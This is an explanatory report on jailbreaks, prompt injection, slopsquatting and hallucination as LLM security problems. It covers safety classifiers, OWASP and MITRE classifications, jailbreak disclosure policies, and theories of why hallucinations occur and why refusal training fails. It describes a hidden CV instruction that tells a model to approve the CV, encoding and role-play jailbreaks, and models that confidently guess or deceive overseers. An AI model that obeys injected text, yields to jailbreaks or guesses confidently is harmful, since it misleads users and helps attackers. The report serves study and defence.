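# Jailbreaking tools and factual errors as security problems in large language models

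## What jailbreaks and factual errors are, and when they become security problems

A large language model is a computer system that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to follow instructions. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as writing malicious software. A factual error is any false statement of fact in a model's output, whatever its cause. An attacker can exploit either, and the two also interact, since a jailbroken model can give its attacker a wrong answer.

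### How a model writes and refuses

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most applications make this choice partly random, because always picking the most likely token produces dull output. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2024 article by Russinovich, Salem and two other Microsoft security specialists, explains that a model may therefore recall a fact correctly 99% of the time and get it wrong the other 1%, or recall it for most ways of asking and fail for a few. Unless the developer adds a search tool, the software does not look anything up during this process.

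Models learn to refuse certain requests during later training. Developers show the model example requests with the answers they want, then adjust it according to people's ratings of its answers. Both steps teach the model to follow acceptable instructions and decline the rest. A refusal is therefore also predicted text, learned from examples, and the model may not refuse an unacceptable request that looks unlike any of them. The training also leaves much of the model's underlying knowledge in place. Russinovich and colleagues describe a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what training allows a model to write and what it is able to write.

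Training alone doesn't stop every harmful request, so developers may add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic used one classifier to screen the user's input and another to screen the model's output as it streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own. Developers can also control access and monitor logs afterwards. To the user, a block by the classifier looks much like a refusal by the model, but an attacker has to get past both.

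### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the forbidden subject the hazard (such as violent crime) and the trick for getting past the model's refusal the attack (such as role-play or putting the request into code). This distinction helps because anyone can try the same attack on every hazard, and the most useful thing to know about an attack is how many hazards it works on.

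A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works consistently on a majority of the test questions in a given domain, in their case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a lesser grade, the minor jailbreak, in which a user gets past a classifier but obtains nothing dangerous. This can happen because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A report that says only that someone "jailbroke" a model could mean any of these. Much of the search for jailbreaks is now automated with jailbreaking tools, which are software that generates, sends and scores jailbreak attempts. Testers and attackers can use the same tool.

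Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained about this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's document, because it receives both as text to continue.

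In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, whereas in the CV case an outsider attacks the user, who may never find out. The model need not produce anything its developer prohibits for the outsider's attack to work. An attack can also combine the two if the hidden text contains a jailbreak.

### Kinds of factual error

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates errors that contradict a supplied text from errors about the world. For example, a model's summary might say that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the supplied article says the regulator approved it in 2019. Anyone can catch that error by reading the article, but catching an error about the world takes outside knowledge. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a claim that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar.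 Insulin lowers blood sugar further and could kill the patient.

A summary can match its source and still be false because the source is false. This matters for security because an attacker may have written the source, and comparing the summary with it won't reveal the error.

Many writers call all of these errors hallucinations, but a narrower definition is more useful here. A hallucination is a factual error in which the model makes up something that does not exist, such as a source, a software package or a web address. Russinovich and colleagues left an example in their own article, a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had invented, with a link that leads to a paper on astrophysics. An invented name differs from an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, because nobody owns the name yet, and in some systems anyone can claim it.

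### The test for a security problem

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines security in terms of an asset worth protecting, a deliberate adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. If we add the outcome, we can test whether a fault is a security problem by asking what the asset is, who the attacker is, what the attacker can actually do, and what harm results. A fault that causes harm without an attacker is a reliability problem, which Lin and colleagues would call a "safety" problem. Their example is a user who relies on wrong medical advice that a model gave because of gaps in its training data. Reliability problems aren't necessarily less serious, since the patient may be hurt as badly as in any attack. But security problems need a different remedy, because better accuracy helps against chance errors, while an attacker looks for the errors that remain.

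The same physical event can be a safety failure or a security failure, depending on its cause. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large models, gives the example of a robot that fails to see an obstacle. This is a safety failure if the robot simply misperceives the obstacle, but a security failure if someone has stuck a specially designed patch on it to cause the error.

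A factual error about a software package can easily become a security problem. Programmers build on free packages from public repositories such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), which accept anonymous uploads with little vetting. A developer might ask a model for code and get an answer that includes a command to install a package that does not exist. If nobody has registered the name, the error is a reliability problem, because the command fails and the developer loses a few minutes.

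Suppose that an attacker had earlier asked the model similar questions, noticed the invented name, and published malicious code under it. The model gives the developer exactly the same output as before, and the developer types the same command, but this time the command succeeds. This case meets every part of the test: the asset is the developer's machine and whatever it can reach, the attacker is whoever registered the name, the repository lets them register it, and the harm is that their code runs. This attack is called slopsquatting. Its counterpart on the web is a phantom domain, which is a domain that a model invents and that an attacker has registered or could register.

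The slopsquatter predicts the error and waits for it, rather than causing it. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car's navigation system that occasionally sends drivers to an empty field, where someone who knows about the error is waiting. The attack depends on the error being repeatable, because a package name invented only once would be of little use to an attacker. The errors often are repeatable. In the paper's tests, about 45% of the invented names came back every time a model was asked the same question again.

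An attacker can also cause factual errors, for example through prompt injection or data poisoning. With prompt injection, Russinovich and colleagues warn, someone who controls a document the model reads may be able to make it alter facts in its answer. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in what a model trains on or retrieves. These errors easily meet the test for a security problem if the attacker has real access to the material and somebody acts on the false answer.

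Cases where a defender acts on a false security finding are harder to classify. Suppose a company has a model check its code, and engineers spend a week on a reported flaw that does not exist. This affects a security team, but it is a reliability problem because there is no attacker. Passing code that does contain a flaw is worse, because an attacker may later use the flaw to break in without ever touching the model. The security problem is then the flaw in the code, and the model's error is a reliability failure that left it open. The error becomes an attack on the model only if someone caused it deliberately, for instance by planting reassuring text in the code. Human checking helps less than one would hope. Russinovich and colleagues cite one study in which people tended to trust AI answers even when these were wrong, and another in which people followed a robot's directions in an emergency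 just after watching it perform badly.

The attacker in a jailbreak is usually easy to identify. Suppose a user asks a model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model refuses, but the user tries a jailbreak and the model writes the program. The user is the attacker, the assets are the files of the people the user means to extort, and the user can rephrase and retry until the safeguards fail. If the program works, the harm is clear. How much of it to blame on the jailbreak depends on the capability gain, which is what an attacker can do with the model's help that other available tools would not allow. A user who could have downloaded the same program elsewhere has gained little. If a curious user runs the same jailbreak and deletes the result, the weakness is real and someone should fix it, but it has not yet hurt anyone.

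A jailbroken model sometimes gives the attacker a wrong answer, and that error can help the victim. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses under two jailbreaks that disguise the request and the answer. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first jailbreak and 49% under the second. Blind guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the first jailbreak removed most of the ability that made the model worth attacking. But the loss varied between the two jailbreaks, which is less reassuring, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find versions that reduce accuracy less.

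Anthropic applies the same point in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Under the scale, a technique's capability gain is lower if only some of its many outputs work, because the attacker needs the expertise to tell which ones do. Faulty outputs probably hinder attackers less in programming than in laboratory work. An attacker can run a faulty program, see it crash and ask again, whereas checking a laboratory procedure is slow and risky.

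### Three rates and what goes into them

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of prohibited requests, for which an attack is scored as successful. If a tester sends 200 jailbreak attempts and 37 get a harmful answer, the rate is 37/200, or 18.5%. Some of those requests might have worked without the jailbreak. If 22 of the 200 get a harmful answer when sent plainly, the baseline is 11%, and the jailbreak accounts for a rise of only 7.5 percentage points. Maple and colleagues found similar rates across eight models, with 11.08% unsafe answers to plain requests and 18.65% under jailbreaks. They had picked requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely, so a baseline well above zero is expected.

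An attack success rate can change greatly depending on its denominator and on what counts as success. If a tool makes 20 attempts at each of 10 prohibited requests and succeeds exactly once on 8 of them, it has succeeded in 4% of attempts (8 of 200) but on 80% of requests (8 of 10). The 80% matters to an attacker who can retry freely. What counts as success is up to the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition. Some studies count any answer that is not an outright refusal, some require a real attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. A vague, useless reply therefore counts as a success under the loosest of these standards but not under the strictest.

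Spracklen and colleagues define the hallucination rate for software packages as the number of invented packages divided by all the packages a model names. If a model names 1,000 packages and 50 are in no repository, the rate is 5%. Their average over 16 models was 19.6%, with commercial models near 5%, but they chose the models in early 2024 and all are now old. The rate is measured per package name, so the share of answers containing an invented package can be higher. If those 1,000 names came from 200 answers, the 50 invented ones could be spread over as many as 50 answers, or a quarter of the total. Rates for other kinds of factual error may be measured per claim or per answer, so two hallucination rates are often not comparable.

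A false positive is a harmless request or output that a safeguard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged. A classifier that blocks 50 out of 100,000 harmless requests has a false positive rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of all real traffic, a figure that includes both correct flags and false positives. When nearly all traffic is harmless, this figure is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

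Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 590 requests. Roughly 500 of them, or 85%, are harmless.

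## How standards, vendors and surveys classify them

A widely used list of security risks for language models includes errors that involve no attacker. Three large AI companies, however, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, even though jailbreaks are deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards.

### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. On August 3, OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the security risks of software built on language models. The list has no legal force. Auditors and corporate buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing for these risks.

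OWASP ranks prompt injection first, as it did in the previous edition of its list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises OWASP's definition, which covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. A legitimate user can therefore inject a prompt by accident. OWASP calls an injection direct if the user supplies the input and indirect if the model picks it up from outside material, such as a web page. Under this definition, a jailbreak is a direct injection intended to make the model break its safety rules.

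Willison complained about this merger, which puts a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV and a user who wants ransomware under one entry. The grouping makes some sense for developers, because OWASP's main advice applies to both cases. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. But this helps much less against a jailbreak whose product is the text itself, since removing a chatbot's access to email doesn't stop a user from reading its answer.

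Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh on OWASP's list. OWASP defines it as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an AI agent's action. An error therefore counts if a person or system might act on it, whether or not an attacker is involved. The previous edition's entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, makes this explicit. One of its two scenarios is slopsquatting. In the other, a company releases a medical chatbot that isn't accurate enough, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. The entry also cites a customer's successful lawsuit against Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot, and the fake court cases that ChatGPT generated for lawyers.

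Under the test in the previous section, only the slopsquatting case is a security problem. OWASP includes the others because its list covers anything that can hurt an organisation that deploys a model, including lawsuits and a damaged reputation. That scope is reasonable for a list of business risks, but an error's presence on the list does not show that an attacker can exploit it.

The entry's name has also changed. In 2023 it was "Overreliance", which put the fault with users who trusted the model too much. The current wording also covers software that acts on a false answer before anyone reads it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security software company, gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent ticket about a flaw it has invented. Since December 2025, OWASP has kept a separate list for models that act as agents, with their own tools and memory.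 Copying an invented package name from a chat falls under the older list, while an agent installing the package by itself probably belongs on the newer one.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its contributors' votes against a record of incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking and votes for three quarters. The two rankings differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation ranked near the bottom by votes and near the top by incidents.

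OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because security teams work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if successful ones went unreported. The count for misinformation also needs care because, as Respan notes, the incidents came from a database of AI harms as well as from vulnerability databases. Since the entry does not require an attacker, an invented citation used by a lawyer could count as much as a malicious package. The record suggests that false answers often cause trouble, but it doesn't show how often attackers exploit them. Incident counts also don't measure severity. Positions on the list mostly reflect what practitioners worry about, with a modest adjustment for recorded incidents.

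### NIST and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" rather than "hallucination" for false content that a model presents with confidence. Its profile of generative AI risks lists confabulation separately from information security, so NIST can count an error as a risk without treating it as a security problem. NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which includes jailbreaks but not chance errors because it covers only deliberate attacks.

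The US non-profit MITRE catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems in ATLAS. According to unsigned notes on the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the February 2026 version lists 84 techniques. ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking, though the notes describe a jailbreak as the use of injection to make a model ignore its guardrails, which is close to OWASP's view.

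ATLAS also covers attacks that exploit names invented by models, for example by registering them. It catalogues attack techniques, so it has no reason to list an invented name that nobody has tried to exploit, whereas OWASP would list it if a developer was likely to believe it.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Most large software companies have a vulnerability disclosure programme that lets outsiders report security flaws. Some of these programmes, called bug bounties, pay for good reports. AI companies disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in them. The fullest comparison is in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave on August 3, 2026. Both have a stake in the question, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers before release.

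Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) say they exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes. Any programme they have covers traditional flaws, such as a way to steal company data or get into another user's account. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of some jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks for cyberattacks from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't pay for them.

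Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for such issues because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the reporting buttons inside its products instead. An engineer can often repair an ordinary software flaw by changing the faulty code, and the company can then close the report. But a model's refusals come from training on examples, and there may be no single faulty part to change. Google's policy doesn't imply that jailbreaks are harmless, since a company can take a problem seriously and still send it to a different team.

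Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that repairs take years. They say that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried two of Google's reporting tools. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but gives no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happens next. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the technique rather than a single bad answer. The lack of a suitable way to report jailbreaks is the stronger objection, because a company needs to know that a universal jailbreak exists even if fixing it takes years.

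SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, and someone may still have read the message. He and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this possibility in 2024 but have no direct evidence that it explains any company's silence.

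### Confidentiality, grading and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies that do accept jailbreak reports impose secrecy with no end date. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for some secrecy, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the company has blocked it. But in ordinary software security, a researcher traditionally waits a few months for a fix and then publishes, and can warn other affected companies in the meantime.

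A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's, so warning other companies is important, but it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may do so. The agreements also keep governments and the public from learning how often jailbreaks succeed and how quickly companies respond. This probably also affects the incident counts that OWASP used. If three companies don't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and two require many of their reporters to keep quiet, few jailbreaks will reach a public vulnerability database, however common they are.

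Companies also grade the reports themselves, usually against criteria that the researcher can't see. One company may rate a jailbreak as severe while another rates the same jailbreak as trivial. A company that advertises how well its models withstand testing has an obvious reason to underrate severity, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no count of reports that a company graded wrongly. Outside ratings don't resolve this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Google evidently didn't get a lower grade for excluding jailbreaks, which the other two companies accept.

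Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make some changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements could still cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period. They should also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. Each company should accept reports all year and publish its grading criteria, ideally letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Several of these changes would cost little, and Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks already works partly this way.

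Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and grade them on one scale. It would check who is submitting, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a period of secrecy while the companies work on a fix. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from company contributions, and release figures on how many jailbreaks had affected each model and how long the fixes took. The clearinghouse would be based on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988.

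In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers can use it when a company has no suitable channel for reports, but it is at an early stage and can't make a company respond.

The comparison with software flaws is also imperfect. A fix for a jailbreak may block the reported wording but miss a close variant, or the weakness may return in the next model, so a clearinghouse would need a rule for deciding when a jailbreak counts as fixed. It would also hold an unusually dangerous collection of working techniques. And because the AI companies would fund the bounties and help write the grading scale, it would still have some of the conflict of interest it is meant to solve. These problems call for careful design, but they don't justify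 having no reporting channel.

### Disagreement among surveys

Researchers who survey the field agree that jailbreaks are a security problem but disagree about whether factual errors are, mostly because they classify problems by different criteria.

One criterion is whether there is an attacker. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, which covers models that handle images or sound as well as text. They call hallucination mainly a reliability issue because it does not involve an active attacker, but they still include it among the safety threats they survey, alongside jailbreaks and data poisoning. Hallucination fits awkwardly in their table of studies, where its rows have only dashes in the columns for the attacker's abilities.

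The survey's examples include both unintended errors and attacks. A model may match part of a medical scan to the wrong clinical concept because its training linked images and words badly, but an attacker can also cause a mismatch between image and words by making small changes to an image.

Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts threats into four categories: prompt injection and jailbreaking, attacks such as data poisoning, misuse by criminals, and the risks of autonomous agents. It leaves out hallucination and covers false content only when someone wants it, for example as disinformation. The scheme doesn't require an outside attacker, since the agent category includes models that develop hidden goals and deceive the people in charge of them. This fits the usual definition of security only if the model itself counts as the adversary.

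*Data Security in Large Language Models*, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues first released in August 2025 and later extended to cover studies up to May 2026, sorts threats by the role data plays in them. In data poisoning, data is the target, because the attacker tampers with it. In a jailbreak, data is the vector, because the attack is in the text of the request. In hallucination, data is the source, because gaps, outdated facts or contradictions in the training material lead to false answers. Under this scheme, an old encyclopaedia in the training data is enough to create a security risk, even without an attacker. The category is therefore very broad, and the survey puts social bias in it for the same reason.

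Chen, Zhou and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone plants a misleading detail in a description of a patient, and the model may then confidently elaborate on it. Their support for this example is hard to trace because the reference they give is one they use elsewhere for a study of prompt injection in Bing Chat and coding tools.

The number of papers in such a survey is not evidence that hallucination is a security problem either. Chen, Zhou and colleagues selected 94 studies by searching for papers that mentioned security together with terms such as "jailbreak", "bias" or "hallucination", so they had decided to treat hallucination as a security topic before they counted any papers. Their survey is useful for finding research on how attackers might exploit false answers, but not for judging how much harm those answers have done.

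Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, go furthest in joining the two subjects. They call jailbreaking "a structural hallucination" because, they argue, both come from limits built into the models. Yet they also propose to separate the two by intent and trigger, which is close to asking whether there is an attacker. These positions are hard to reconcile because they at one point describe a jailbreak as the generation of "incorrect or inappropriate outputs", which would include a wrong date even when nobody was attacking the model.

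## What theory says about their causes

Most theorists explain factual errors and jailbreaks separately. The leading account of factual errors is statistical and involves no attacker, while accounts of jailbreaks concern how refusal training fails under deliberate pressure. Chen and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking is a kind of hallucination, in which case the two faults should share a cause. One paper's attempt to derive both from the same mathematics has serious gaps.

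### How true training text can produce false answers

False training data can cause false answers, but a model can also acquire a tendency to make errors from text that contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

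The argument compares two tasks: writing true statements and recognising them. Sort all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For the recognition task, a tester draws half the items from genuine text and half at random from the errors, and asks which are valid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The tester marks a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

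error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The weaker requirement here is that texts above the threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of genuine text.

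The inequality holds because each kind of recognition mistake leads to errors in writing. If the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold, it will write that text too often. If true texts fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must still write below-threshold texts about as often as they occur in genuine text, and most of the below-threshold texts it could write are false.

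Suppose a model must state someone's birthday, the date is not in its training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the tester marks every date as invalid, including the right one. The model therefore gets the valid half of the recognition task wrong, so its error rate on the whole task is 1/2. With one valid answer and δ = 0, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

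A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but people often do state birthdays, so it would predict their writing badly and δ would be large. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold texts up or down together would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the later version, trained with rewards, was less so.

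### Facts that appear only once

The bound is more concrete for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be predicted from a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked these facts to error rates, and the 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. A base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

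The share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how often the model will face a question its training never covered. This comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

The full bound also subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of facts were seen once, there are 364 wrong dates and calibration is perfect, a million examples guarantee an error rate of at least only about 7.7%, and a billion guarantee at least about 19%. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be raised by much.

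In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that an experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms this relationship. They also discuss book and article titles, which fit the theory less well. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear many times in training. Titles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, but models are notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

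Counting letters is a clearer example of a model poorly suited to its task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives text as tokens, so it does not process individual letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

Invented software packages probably resemble invented references more than unknown birthdays, since popular packages appear many times in training text. A slopsquatter needs an error to repeat, but the theory does not predict whether it will. Its bound applies to the total error rate and does not distinguish errors that repeat from errors that vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, so an attacker could not have prepared for the next one. But almost half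 of the invented package names in Spracklen and colleagues' tests recurred every time.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The theorem doesn't explain why errors survive later training, when developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance instead of only training it to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined in their 2025 paper graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts.

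They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. Abstaining scores zero, so the two options are equal at 75% confidence. At 80% the expected score from answering is +0.2, so the model should answer, but at 70% it is −0.2, so the model should abstain. The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.

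For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. They tested the method on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The percentages of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores and are accurate to within about a point.

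| Model | Right, without the method | Right, with it | Wrong, without the method | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the method, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues then told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as deducting a point for each wrong answer. Under this rule, the method improved all four scores. When abstaining earned nothing, they used a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and the scores improved slightly.

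Stating the scoring rule didn't eliminate overconfidence. When abstaining earned 0.75 or 0.9 points, equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models without the method would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't test whether such scores caused the models to hallucinate. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. There is some evidence that the incentive to guess is not overwhelming. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors than its older o4-mini, even though o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be. A model that performs well when told the scoring rule may still guess when nobody mentions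 one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), which Cossio summarises, seems to contradict this account. It uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues list every model in some class, at every stage of its training, and define the "true" answer to each question to differ from the answer the next model on the list would give. Every model on the list is then wrong about something, and a longer version of the proof makes each model wrong infinitely often. Cossio concludes that developers can't eliminate hallucination and should concentrate on detecting and containing it.

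OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says that models can abstain, so hallucinations are not inevitable. The paper gives an example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know".

The two results are compatible because they count abstentions differently. In Xu and colleagues' setting, each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a failure unless it happens to be that output. No system can answer everything correctly. Avoiding false assertions matters more for security, and a system can do that, although it will answer fewer questions. Diagonalisation shows only that errors exist, not how often they occur, and the questions it constructs may be nothing like those people ask.

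Answering less may greatly limit a model's valid output. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Searching the web doesn't remove the problem either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

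### Why refusal training can fail

Theories of jailbreaks focus on refusal training. The most influential account, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), gives two reasons why refusals fail.

The first proposed cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, for example by adding a harmless-looking rule about the answer's form that the model would break by refusing. The model has then been strongly trained both to comply and to refuse, and sometimes it complies.

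The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend further than its refusal training. The text it first learned from includes rare languages and ways of encoding text, while its refusal examples are far fewer and mostly in plain language. A model may therefore interpret a disguised request well enough to answer it but fail to identify it as one to refuse. This can make a more capable model easier to attack in some ways. Wei and colleagues found that some encoded requests worked on GPT-4 but not on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because the smaller model couldn't decode them.

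Experiments on models from 2023 support this account, but it doesn't prove that training must fail. The two reasons overlap, since a single attack can exploit both. The account helps explain why new disguises keep working after developers have trained against old ones, but it can't be used to predict how many would still work after much broader training.

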